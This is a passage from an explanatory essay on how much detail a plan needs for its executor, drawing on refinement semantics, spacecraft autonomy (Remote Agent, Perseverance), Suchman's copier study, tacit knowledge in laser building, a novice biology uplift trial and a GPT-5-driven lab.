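The explanation probably isn't complete. A loss of 20 points is large compared with a success rate of 12.8%, so the coarse-trained agents were getting something from their instructions. They may have used the instructions to tell which stage the job had reached, which they couldn't learn from the goal alone. The coarse instructions were also more repetitive, with 94 different tokens against 140 in the fine ones, which could have made them easier to learn. The researchers also looked inside the models to see whether coarse training shifted attention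 from text to image. They found a clear shift in the diffusion models, a weaker one in the sequential models and none in the third kind, and they treat this only as supporting evidence.

Learning from coarse instructions also carried over to fine ones better than the reverse. Agents trained only on fine instructions succeeded 34.9% of the time on steps of width 0 but 1.0% of the time at width 3. Agents trained only on coarse instructions succeeded 26.3% of the time at width 0 and 22.9% at width 3. Training on a mixture gave the best results. Agents trained mostly on fine instructions, with some medium and coarse ones, reached 50.2% at width 0 and 34.3% at width 3, so they beat the agents trained only on coarse instructions even at width 3. No agent succeeded in the widest group.

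When the agents failed on long tasks made of narrow steps, they tended to undo what they had already achieved and repeat the same actions. At width 3 and above, they mostly stopped acting.

The U-shape suggests that an agent may succeed on a coarse plan without interpreting it. An agent told to put the teapot on the stove may do so because it interpreted the instruction, or because it always does that in a kitchen with a teapot. The difference shows only when someone wants something unusual, such as leaving the teapot where it is and boiling water in a pan.

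The experiment was limited to fairly small models trained for the purpose, in a grid world where every action is one of a fixed list. It didn't include the large general-purpose models that now carry out many plans. Computing a width also requires a symbolic description of the world and the shortest plan through it, and nobody has either for an instruction like "secure funding". Huang and colleagues offer width as a tool for controlled studies and don't claim that it can measure everyday instructions. They varied only how finely they divided a task and didn't study vagueness, which is a separate reason an instruction can be hard to follow.

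### Who picks the refinement

A coarse step can be broken into detailed steps in several ways, and so far it hasn't mattered which one the executor picks. The simulated home tracks whether a shoe has stains or dust on it, but not whether the agent has ruined it. With real shoes, some methods can remove the dirt but ruin the shoe, so it matters a great deal who chooses the method.

Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed an angelic semantics for abstract steps, which defines the effect of a step as the set of all situations that some refinement of it can reach. A coarse plan counts as a solution if that set includes the goal, meaning at least one way of filling in the details works. They called it angelic because whoever resolves the uncertainty later will do so in the planner's interest.

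This lets a planner commit to a coarse plan before working out the details. The exact set of reachable situations is usually too hard to compute, so the planner uses two approximations. The generous one may include situations that no refinement can reach, while the cautious one includes only situations that some refinement can reach. If the cautious set contains the goal, the plan will work and the planner can fill in the details. If the generous set doesn't contain the goal, the planner can drop the plan without refining it. Otherwise, the planner has to refine the plan further before deciding. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018) builds on the same idea for robots. It adds bounds on cost, so that the search finds the best refinement rather than just one that works.

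The opposite reading comes from the theory of software specification. When a specification leaves a choice open, the program's user can't control how the program makes that choice and has to accept any outcome the specification allows. Computer scientists call this demonic choice. On the demonic reading, a step works only if every refinement of it works.

Suppose the step is "get the stains off these leather shoes", and the executor can wipe them with a wet rag, scrub them with a brush and a little soap, or put them in the washing machine on a hot cycle. All three methods remove the stains, but the hot cycle also ruins the leather, and nobody told the executor to preserve it. On the angelic reading, the step is fine even for an owner who cares about the leather, because wiping with a rag removes the stains without ruining it. The step fails on the demonic reading because the executor could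 choose the hot cycle instead.

Which reading fits depends on who chooses the refinement. A planner that will refine its own plan can use the angelic reading, since it will avoid the washing machine when it does so. If someone else executes the plan, knowing that some refinement works is only reassuring if the executor will find that refinement and prefer it, which requires knowing what the owner wants beyond what the step states. An angelic plan for a separate executor therefore relies on the executor's judgment, even if the planner didn't intend it to.

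A chooser that does its best to satisfy the stated goal isn't enough. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* describes programs in which the programmer leaves some choices blank and an all-knowing chooser fills them in so that the program succeeds. It warns that many of the successful runs may come from choices "abusing" this foresight, in ways that correspond to no algorithm the programmer could easily write down. The remedy is to add assertions, conditions that rule out the unwanted choices. In the shoe-cleaning task, "Don't put them in the washing machine" likewise rules out an unwanted way of cleaning the shoes.

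The demonic reading suggests a test for when a plan has enough detail, although the test does not appear in any of these works. A step that leaves choices open needs no judgment from its executor if every refinement it permits is acceptable. The permitted refinements are those that the wording, the executor's abilities and the surroundings allow. The acceptable ones are those the planner would not complain about afterwards, even for a reason the plan left out. This test is stricter than the angelic reading, which requires only that at least one permitted refinement be acceptable.

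The delivery robot passes when it chooses between two equally close squares, since either will do. De Prony's computers also pass, at least in the part that Roegel reconstructed, because either way of rounding was accurate enough.

The shoe-cleaning step fails the test. The planner can fix it by forbidding the washing machine or specifying the rag. Someone can also lock the laundry room or use a robot that can't open the machine, which shrinks the set of permitted refinements without changing the plan. After any of these fixes, an executor that picks its method at random will do as well as one that chooses carefully.

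Taken literally, the test is very strict. The house contains more than three ways to remove a stain, and no planner can list them all. People hand over steps with terrible refinements every day, and it usually goes well because a sensible person wouldn't consider cutting the stains out with scissors. This relies on the executor's judgment, and the test correctly classifies it that way. A planner can use the test to determine when no judgment is needed. Whether to trust the executor when judgment is needed is a separate decision that depends on the executor and on how bad the worst refinement is.

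In a plan with several steps, a choice that is harmless in one step can spoil a later one. If the executor wipes the shoes with the only clean towel, it can't carry out the later step "dry your hands on the clean towel". With five steps and three refinements each, there are 243 combinations to check instead of 15 separate refinements. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) proves that nobody has to check the combinations if the coarse description of the actions is a "sound abstraction" of the detailed one, meaning roughly that it stays true however the executor fills in the details. One can then choose a refinement for each step independently and never has to go back and change it. The guarantee covers only goals expressible in the coarse description. If that description has no term for the condition of the leather, the executor can complete every step as guaranteed and still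 ruin the shoes.

### Search without judgment, and judgment without search

Width and the test of acceptable refinements measure different things. A sliding-tile puzzle can take a lot of search, but it needs no judgment about purposes, because any legal sequence of moves that solves it is acceptable. If an executor is standing over the bin with a pair of shoes in each hand, the instruction "Throw out the old pair" takes one action and has width 0. The executor may still need to know whether "old" means the pair the owner bought first or the pair that has worn out. Width can be calculated only after somebody has fixed the goal, and fixing the goal often requires judgment.

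Width also changes with what the executor can already do. Libby Levison, writing in *CLiFF Notes*, a 1995 collection of research summaries from the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that general-purpose planners produced steps too general for a machine to execute. A person told to pick up a glass can supply the missing details, such as which hand to use and how high to lift it, but the artificial agents of the time couldn't. She was building a program that would take the planner's steps and work out these details for the agent, based on the object and the agent's body. With such a program, the planner can treat "pick up the glass" as a single action.

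The same can happen at any level. *On Policy Reuse* (2024) sets out a formal language in which one policy can call another, as a computer program calls a subroutine. If a robot comes with a stored routine for cleaning a row of shoes, "clean the ten shoes" drops from width 12 to width 0, because calling the routine is one action. Whoever wrote or trained the routine did the search beforehand and also chose the refinement. If their routine uses the washing machine, the robot will ruin a pair of leather shoes, because it doesn't choose the cleaning method itself.

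## Spacecraft that follow machine-made plans

A spacecraft works largely from stored routines because the people who wrote them are too far away to step in. According to Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, a one-way signal to Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes. An operator who sees a rover heading for a rock is seeing it that many minutes late, and any correction will take just as long to arrive. The planner therefore has to make decisions in advance or leave them to the vehicle.

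### Commands with times attached

Traditionally, mission teams settle almost everything in a timed command sequence, a list of commands, each with an execution time. NASA's *Chapter 15*, part of an online guide to space flight, describes how a team compiles one. The engineers for each subsystem and the scientists for each instrument submit their commands, and a sequencing team merges these into one list in time order. The list typically covers a week to a month or more, but around the closest point of a flyby, a very long list may run within hours.

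All the interpretation happens on the ground, where the team checks the list before sending it. Tech Briefs' *Software for Sequencing Spacecraft Actions* describes a program called SEQ_GEN that generates the commands, predicts what they will do to the spacecraft and warns when they break a rule. Someone still has to decide whether the predicted behaviour is what the team intended. In *Command Errors*, a guide for developers, mattdailis leaves that to the author of the command file, who compares the simulated results with their intent.

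Each command in a sequence depends on the earlier ones having worked and taken about as long as expected. Suppose a sequence starts turning the spacecraft towards an asteroid at 14:00 and takes a picture at 14:20. If the turn takes 25 minutes, the camera still takes its picture at 14:20 and photographs empty sky. Other dependencies are easier to overlook. *Reducing Risk of InSight Surface Operations Through High-Fidelity Command Sequence Modeling* explains that the operators of NASA's InSight Mars lander kept track of the files stored on board, because one sequence could depend on another and deleting or copying files could break the connection.

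Separate fault-protection software monitors the spacecraft's health while the sequence runs. If it finds a serious problem, it puts the spacecraft into a safe mode, which suspends the planned work until people on the ground resolve the problem. According to NASA's guide, a spacecraft will more likely than not enter safe mode at some point during its cruise, and the team must then painstakingly restore normal operations.

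The spacecraft stops instead of improvising because the sequence doesn't include the reasons for its commands. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, point out that a computer running traditional software has "no knowledge of what the intended result was". Software can detect a wrong voltage without knowing the purpose of the interrupted activity, but it would need to know that purpose to choose a good substitute. Stopping also does little harm during a long cruise, but it could lose the whole mission when a probe has one chance to enter orbit, so engineers design sequences such as Cassini's arrival at Saturn to continue through many faults. Bernard and colleagues say that the cost of the analysis limits how often engineers can do this.

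Fixed times are wasteful even when nothing goes wrong. If a drive might take 40 to 60 minutes, a safe schedule has to allow 60, and a rover that finishes early sits idle. NASA's Perseverance rover followed such a schedule for more than two years after landing on Mars in February 2021. On 5 October 2023, the mission switched to On Board Planner, software that adjusts the schedule to how long activities actually take (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Idle time fell significantly, and *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that science productivity rose by more than 10%.

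### From a goal to a camera command

NASA had tried a much larger transfer of decisions in May 1999. Remote Agent, a program from its Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), took control of Deep Space 1, a probe with an ion engine that NASA had launched to test new technology. Bernard and colleagues, who built the program, designed it to accept instructions at six levels of detail:

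| Level | What the ground team sends | What happens on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single commands in real time | The flight software obeys them directly |
| 2 | A command sequence | The executive runs it |
| 3 | A finished plan, as a script | The executive carries it out |
| 4 | A finished plan, as goals | The planner confirms it and passes it on |
| 5 | A plan with some goals not yet worked out | The planner completes it |
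| 6 | Goals | The planner writes the whole plan |

At level 6, the ground team's goals for the experiment were very short. One was to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and another was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Remote Agent's planner turned goals like these into a plan, and its executive turned the plan into commands. A third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults.

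For the orbit goal, for example, the planner used a model of the spacecraft, a set of general statements about what each activity requires. According to the model, determining the orbit required pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for the ones to photograph. It then added an activity called "MICAS take OPNAV images" (MICAS was the camera). The model also required the camera to stay pointed at the asteroid and the engine not to thrust during this activity, so the planner added a turn if the spacecraft was facing the wrong way and scheduled the thrusting for another time.

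The finished plan had only 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out, with ranges of permitted times instead of exact ones. The executive broke the picture-taking activity down into individual snapshots, sent the commands one at a time and checked that the camera stayed on. It had several methods for some activities. To reach a given thrust, for instance, it powered up the engine from standby, but only changed the level if the engine was already thrusting. Programmers had written both methods and the rule for choosing between them, so this was closer to the selection rules in GOMS than to real discretion.

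Suppose the executive switches the camera on. Livingstone predicts what the switch sensor and the current sensor should then read. If the readings differ, it identifies the most likely failure and suggests the easiest remedy, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. The picture-taking activity remains active meanwhile because the planner has allowed spare time for repairs. If every remedy fails, the executive discards the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft on standby and requests a new plan from the planner that works without the camera. The spacecraft still stops safely, but software gets it going again. In the experiment, producing a plan took 50 to 90 minutes.

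Two months before the flight, the managers of Deep Space 1 reviewed a plan for a six-day test and objected that Remote Agent would switch the camera off after each use. They were worried about the thermal effects. The planner's model allowed switching it off and the goals didn't forbid it, so this refinement was permitted even though it wasn't acceptable. The team had already planned to simulate a fault in which the camera's switch was stuck on. They kept the simulated fault active for the whole test so that Remote Agent could never turn the camera off.

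### Thirty-five hours in control

The flight test began on Monday, 17 May. The planner's first search went differently from the ground rehearsal, which alarmed the team, but it still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft's list of asteroids differed from the one they had used in the rehearsal. Later in the test, Remote Agent dealt with the "stuck" camera switch by making a new plan that left the camera on.

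Remote Agent should have stopped the ion engine by about seven on Tuesday morning but hadn't. Telemetry showed that the program was still running and otherwise healthy but had stopped carrying out the plan. Two of the executive's processes were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a safeguard that would have kept the processes from interfering with each other, a mistake that mattered only if one process got ahead at exactly the wrong moment. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, team member Nicola Muscettola said the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug.

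The team stopped the test after meeting about 70% of its objectives. They wrote a fix for the bug, but Deep Space 1's managers decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. The managers did accept a new six-hour scenario, which the team designed and tested overnight, because they thought the bug was unlikely to recur in so short a time. They were apparently more comfortable giving the software new goals than changing it.

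During the second run, a message about the engine's state got lost on its way to Remote Agent, so the program was wrong about that state. The error turned out to be harmless, but an executor that relies on feedback can go wrong in this way even if its plan and reasoning are sound. After controlling the spacecraft for 29 hours in the first run and six in the second, Remote Agent had completed the remaining objectives, including responses to three simulated failures.

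The team set these objectives itself, and the test was cautious. Remote Agent controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems, the faults it handled were simulated, and a single command could shut it off. The test showed that a spacecraft could work from a few goals for a day or so. That spared the ground team from writing out every command, but it gave them much more behaviour to test. In a two-day scenario, the program might have to make a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds. The team chose 88 test cases at and around the times when the plan's structure would change. From the results, they estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of the possible starting times, and they prepared procedures for that case.

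### Driving to a waypoint

Terrain adds to the uncertainty for a rover. *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers* says that the operators of Spirit and Opportunity couldn't plan some activities until they knew how earlier ones had gone, because they were unsure of the terrain and of whether the rover had completed its planned movements. A more detailed plan wouldn't have helped, because they didn't yet have the information to put in it.

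In a directed drive, the human drivers specify each movement, such as going forward three metres and then turning 20 degrees. This suits short stretches that they can see clearly in the rover's images, but if the wheels slip, the later movements start from the wrong place. Alternatively, the drivers can give the rover waypoints and let its software find a way between them. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) defines waypoints as fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, and says that drivers usually place them no more than 100 metres apart. Perseverance's navigation system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles on the way. Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the rover was using AutoNav for most of its driving.

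On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater, following waypoints generated by Anthropic's Claude models. JPL calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. The claim refers to the waypoints, because AutoNav was already choosing the paths between them. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and slope data, then laid out a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which human drivers also use.

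JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. They also reviewed the route themselves, and Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. In the one it describes, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided up the route there more precisely than Claude had. Sand can strand a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009.

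The two accounts don't quite agree. JPL says that Claude used the same imagery and data that human planners use, whereas Anthropic says Claude hadn't seen the ground-level images that led to this change. JPL also says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, which can be true only of the first version. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but that estimate is reported by Anthropic, which makes Claude, and neither organisation compares Claude's route with one a human would have planned over the same ground. The method worked on both drives, with experts checking it.

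Because the plan was detailed, engineers could check it before the rover moved. They can run a list of coordinates and commands through a simulator and see where the rover ends up, but they can't do that with "explore the crater rim". The executor needed much less intelligence than the AI system that made the plan.

The rover still had choices to make on the way. JPL's animation of the second drive shows several possible paths fanning out in front of it as it moves. Nobody steers a Mars rover while it is driving, whoever planned the route, although ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days* makes this sound new.

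### Whether steering round a rock counts

Suppose a rock lies between Perseverance and its next waypoint. AutoNav detects the rock, compares the ways round it and picks one. This is goal-directed, closed-loop execution, but AutoNav chooses only which permitted path to take. The planner gives the target as coordinates, and the rover has arrived when it is close enough to them. Engineers have decided beforehand which manoeuvres the rover can make and what counts as a hazard. If the hazard rules are right, every permitted path is acceptable, so the step passes the test from the shoe-cleaning case.

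One could object that this is still goal pursuit, since the rover has a destination and tries another way if one is blocked. Bernard and colleagues describe Remote Agent's executive as "goal-oriented", and define a goal as a state that must hold for a specified time, such as a device being on between two given moments. If the executive finds the device off, it issues whatever commands will turn it on again. If a plan that needs no intelligent interpretation must also leave no goals to its executor, neither Remote Agent's plans nor a list of waypoints would qualify.

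The objection is right that these machines pursue goals, but so does a thermostat, and none of them has to infer the intent behind its instructions. "Reach these coordinates" and "keep this device on" leave the rover and the executive nothing to interpret. Even when Remote Agent's planner couldn't fit in every goal, it dropped those that people had given low priority. Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent's behavior was not qualitatively different from ordinary attitude control, which also acts on the spacecraft's current state without waiting for an operator, and that engineers can predict both within certain bounds.

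That comparison is too generous to the planner. Elsewhere, the same report says that no methods yet existed for characterising how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations, so it was hard to say within what limits the system was sure to act correctly. A search through many interacting constraints can produce plans that nobody expected, as the managers found with the camera. The planner had no way of considering their wishes about the camera, so it hadn't misread them. It searched the possibilities its model allowed, and people had to notice that one was unwelcome.

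Narrow feedback control of this kind means the planner doesn't have to foresee every rock, but it doesn't help when the plan is no longer the right one. Suppose the mission's scientists would gladly have abandoned a drive to examine a rock in Perseverance's way. AutoNav would treat the rock as an obstacle and steer the rover around it. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, hopes that AI tools will one day pick out interesting features from the rover's images for the science team. Such a tool would need some information about what the scientists find interesting, which a list of waypoints doesn't contain.

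## Written procedures followed by people and laboratory robots

The engineers who wrote Perseverance's commands knew what the rover could do and could rehearse the commands on a virtual copy of it, but someone who writes instructions for the public has no such copy of the reader. In 1985, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, published a study of people following instructions from a machine that was running the same plan.

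### Two meanings of "Start"

The machine was a large photocopier with a computer-based help system. The user specified what to copy and how, and the system chose a plan for the job and showed the steps on a video display. The last instruction on each screen called for an action that the copier could detect, such as closing a cover, and completing that action brought up the next screen.

Suchman videotaped people using the system for the first time, often in pairs, because two people working together tend to say aloud what they think is going on. She arranged the transcripts in four columns: what the users did that the machine couldn't detect, what they did that it could, what it showed them, and the designers' reasons. The machine could detect only a small part of what the users did.

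In one session, two users wanted four copies of a loose document with several pages. The instruction was to put all the pages in the document handler together. They put in only the first, probably because they were used to copiers that take one page at a time, and pressed Start. They meant to make four copies of page one, but the button's function was to make four copies of whatever was in the handler.

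After the machine made four copies, one user asked, "So it made four of the first?" The display showed only that the copies had been made, which fitted her understanding, so she replaced page one with page two. But the machine couldn't finish the first job until the handler was empty, so it displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought she had already done that. The users were now waiting for the machine to copy page two, which they had to remove before it could continue.

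Suchman acknowledges that a page-counting sensor would have caught this particular mistake. But she knew what the users were trying to do only because she could hear them talking, and the machine couldn't hear them.

Other users corrected their own misreadings. One was told to pull a latch and lift up to the left. She struggled with the latch because it wouldn't move the way she thought the instruction meant, so she looked at the picture for something that would and said, "Oh, the whole thing."

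Suchman concluded that instructions are always incomplete, and that readers complete them by looking at their situation. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. She thought vagueness was an advantage in a plan, because the details of an action depend on circumstances the planner can't know. This is close to the plan-as-communication view, and her tapes are better evidence for that view than the account of three people walking to a subway station.

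They don't show how often instructions fail, because she chose tasks that she had already seen cause trouble. They also don't show that every executor has to fill gaps in its instructions. The copier ran its side of the plan without interpreting anything, although the same plan was full of gaps for the people using it. The machine compared its current state with the state each step required and displayed the first outstanding step.

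How much an author needs to write also depends on whether the author can watch someone follow the instructions. Suchman cites Julie Burke's 1982 study of instructors who taught people to assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, the instructors began with very short descriptions and added more if the learner seemed lost. When they wrote the instructions or recorded them on tape, they tended to describe too much, apparently to prevent problems they wouldn't be there to see.

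### A laser that failed on the bench

Suchman's users misunderstood what the designers wanted. Readers can also fail when they fully understand what the writer wants, as British physicists did around 1970 when they tried to copy a new kind of laser.

The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which physicists had found very hard to achieve. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) describes interviews at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

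In a much later interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, the sociologist of science Collins gave an example of what the visitors learned. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Only the second arrangement worked, because this laser depends on very short pulses and a long lead has a high inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current.

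The diagram was correct, but a circuit diagram shows which parts are connected and doesn't show where to place them, so it permitted both arrangements when only one was acceptable. It therefore fails the test from the shoe-cleaning case, where knowing what the owner wanted would have been enough to avoid the washing machine. The diagram's readers knew the author's goal, a working laser, and shared it, but they also needed to know that the length of the lead mattered.

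Often the author didn't know such details either. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer. He had noticed this only because of his earlier experience, since everyone then thought the inductance was insignificant. One British group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it didn't work and they couldn't explain why.

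Instructions can also be too strict. One laboratory supplied another with equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. The receiving laboratory found this impossibly difficult. A second British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both groups' lasers worked, so the extra precision made no difference. Collins estimates that the laboratory that struggled with the machining could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the other two groups.

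Collins calls what passed between the laboratories tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. He argues that all knowledge is partly tacit, and that some of it may be impossible to put into words even in principle. The laser is weak support for the second claim, because once somebody knows that the lead must be short, they can say so in one sentence, as Collins did in an interview.

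Scientists also deliberately withheld some information. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that its articles contained enough to prove that it had succeeded but never enough for others to copy the work. Scientists who received visitors admitted that they answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. This kept their secrets because the visitors didn't know what to ask.

Collins mentions a better test, an article that tried to include everything, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. When an American university laboratory set out to build the laser from it, its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to use graphite instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to do the machining. The attempt was still under way when Collins wrote.

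The same problem has arisen outside laser research and since the 1970s. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that Western scientists had only recently managed to repeat measurements on sapphire that Russian scientists had made twenty years earlier, and attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

The physicists were experts who could telephone other experts. A beginner with a language model can ask it anything at any time, but the model can't inspect the bench directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much people can do in a physical laboratory with this kind of help.

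Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet. A random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, while the rest had language models blocked. The tasks modelled a virology workflow, and the researchers wanted to know whether AI could help novices acquire skills with dangerous uses.

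The researchers told participants what result to achieve and how it would be judged, but left the means almost entirely to them. Participants received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

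The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who got that far was larger in the model group than in the internet group. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

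The trial is also an indirect test of written guidance. It compared participants who had access to models with participants who didn't, and nobody had to follow a single fixed plan. Those in the model group could return to a model whenever they got stuck, and 60% of them sent it pictures. Both groups could read written guidance online, and neither had a human teacher. The completion rates don't show whether participants who failed had bad instructions or carried out good ones badly.

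There are signs of both. In one task, users of the models submitted requests sooner but were no more likely to get them right, because the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, which better manual skill would not have fixed. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text at conveying techniques such as keeping a sample sterile or seeing whether cells look healthy.

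Tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than it seems, because people can learn some hands-on skills without personal contact. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it with neither a mentor nor a language model. The group did have weeks to practise, unlimited attempts and videos to copy, so the result doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

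The trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since people may get better at using models and developers may add tools that do some of the work.

### What a robot needs to be told

A laboratory robot isn't clumsy like a beginner, but it can't learn what to do by watching a video, so the planner has to write into the protocol the details that a trained reader would fill in.

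Suppose the methods section of a paper reports that each reaction contained a salt at a concentration of 10 millimolar. A biologist can work from that, but a dispensing machine must be given a volume, which depends on how concentrated the laboratory's bottle of salt solution is. A 20-microlitre reaction needs 2 microlitres from a 100-millimolar bottle but only 0.2 from a 1,000-millimolar one, which may be too little for the machine to dispense accurately. The machine's instructions must also specify which well of the plate to fill, how many times to repeat the reaction, and where the controls go.

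*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which a language model had to supply this information. GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-up cells. The aim was to reduce the cost per gram of a fluorescent protein that researchers use as a benchmark. Robots at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston mixed the ingredients and measured the results, which GPT-5 used to design the next round.

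GPT-5 wrote each design as a structured file describing one plastic plate with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 recipes, each repeated in four wells, plus controls and samples for calibration. The team had written a schema, a formal description of what such a file must contain. The schema fixed the plate's layout, the controls, the number of repeats and the permitted volumes, and it listed the available ingredients with their concentrations and prices. Before a robot ran any design, software checked it against the schema and would reject it if it called for an ingredient the laboratory didn't stock or a volume outside the limits.

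Smith and colleagues call this a filter for scientific validity, but the constraints they list mostly concern format, supplies and equipment, so a plate of scientifically pointless recipes could pass.

More software then translated each approved design into instructions for the machines. GPT-5's file had to specify what went into each well, but not how a robotic arm should carry the plate between instruments. The laboratory's workflow already used different dispensers depending on the liquid's volume and thickness. As with "store" at the port of Bremen, the finished plan at one level was the starting point for the next, but here engineers had settled nearly all the refinements in advance.

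The first round showed that a design, like the circuit diagram, could be correct in everything its format covered and still go wrong because of something the schema left out. On some plates, results from wells with the same recipe had a typical spread of more than 40% of the average, and GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, changed others to stop ingredients from settling out, and tested these changes by hand. The spread on the median plate then fell to 17%.

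Over six months and six rounds, the robots ran 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best previously published result of $698. R&D World's description of the system as working "with minimal human intervention" is fair for the mixing and measuring, but people prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. Between rounds, they also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, switched to a different DNA template, improved the way they prepared the cell contents, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that reported the previous record. Smith and colleagues credit the large improvement in the fourth round to these changes together. The project had no comparison group in which people or a conventional optimisation program chose the recipes, so it can't show how much of the saving was due to GPT-5.

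The $422 figure also comes from small tubes, which the staff tested by hand. At the same volume, the winning recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates. Smith and colleagues think this is probably because the liquid gets more oxygen in a tube. A recipe that doesn't specify the container is detailed enough for a laboratory that already uses the right one, but a laboratory can't tell from the recipe alone whether it does.

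### Skilled hands and a fixed purpose

The definition of an effective procedure rules out ingenuity but does not cover dexterity, which hardly matters in written calculation because a badly written 7 can still be read as a 7. Dexterity does matter when a worker files an electrode or keeps a sample sterile. The worker may need weeks of practice and has to keep adjusting to what the metal or the cells are doing, but decides nothing about what the electrode or the sample is for.

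An executor can therefore be free to choose the purpose of a step without being able to carry it out, or the reverse. The physicists who wanted a TEA laser were largely free to choose what to do with it, and some wanted it only as a tool for other experiments, but at first they couldn't make it work. Ginkgo's robots dispensed tiny volumes many thousands of times but were not free to choose any of them.

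GPT-5 was in between. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that models connected to a laboratory can propose experiments, run them, learn from the results and "decide what to do next". In this project, deciding what to do next meant choosing the next set of recipes. GPT-5 had a great deal of discretion over the means and could ask for new ingredients, though the staff decided whether to buy them. It couldn't switch to a different protein or disregard the price, because people had chosen the protein and the measure of success, and the file it filled in had no place for any other goal.

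## Language-model planners that write for language-model executors

In the protein project, GPT-5 had to fit its recipes into a file that people had designed, and the file's layout determined how detailed they were. When one language model writes a plan in prose for another, there is usually no such file. The level of detail depends mostly on the planner's prompt, so a developer can change it by editing a sentence. The executor is also a general-purpose model that could have written a plan itself, so it can fill almost any gap, and developers have to choose how many to leave.

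### A plan with no judgment calls

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built AgentCARD, a benchmark for teams in which one model plans and another executes. They used the same pair of prompts for tool use, medical records, financial documents, mathematics and software bugs. The planner's prompt requires a "decision-complete" plan, one that leaves the executor "ZERO judgment calls". Each step must name the exact tool to call, the exact arguments and what to do with the result. For any step that might fail, the plan must also include what to do if it does.

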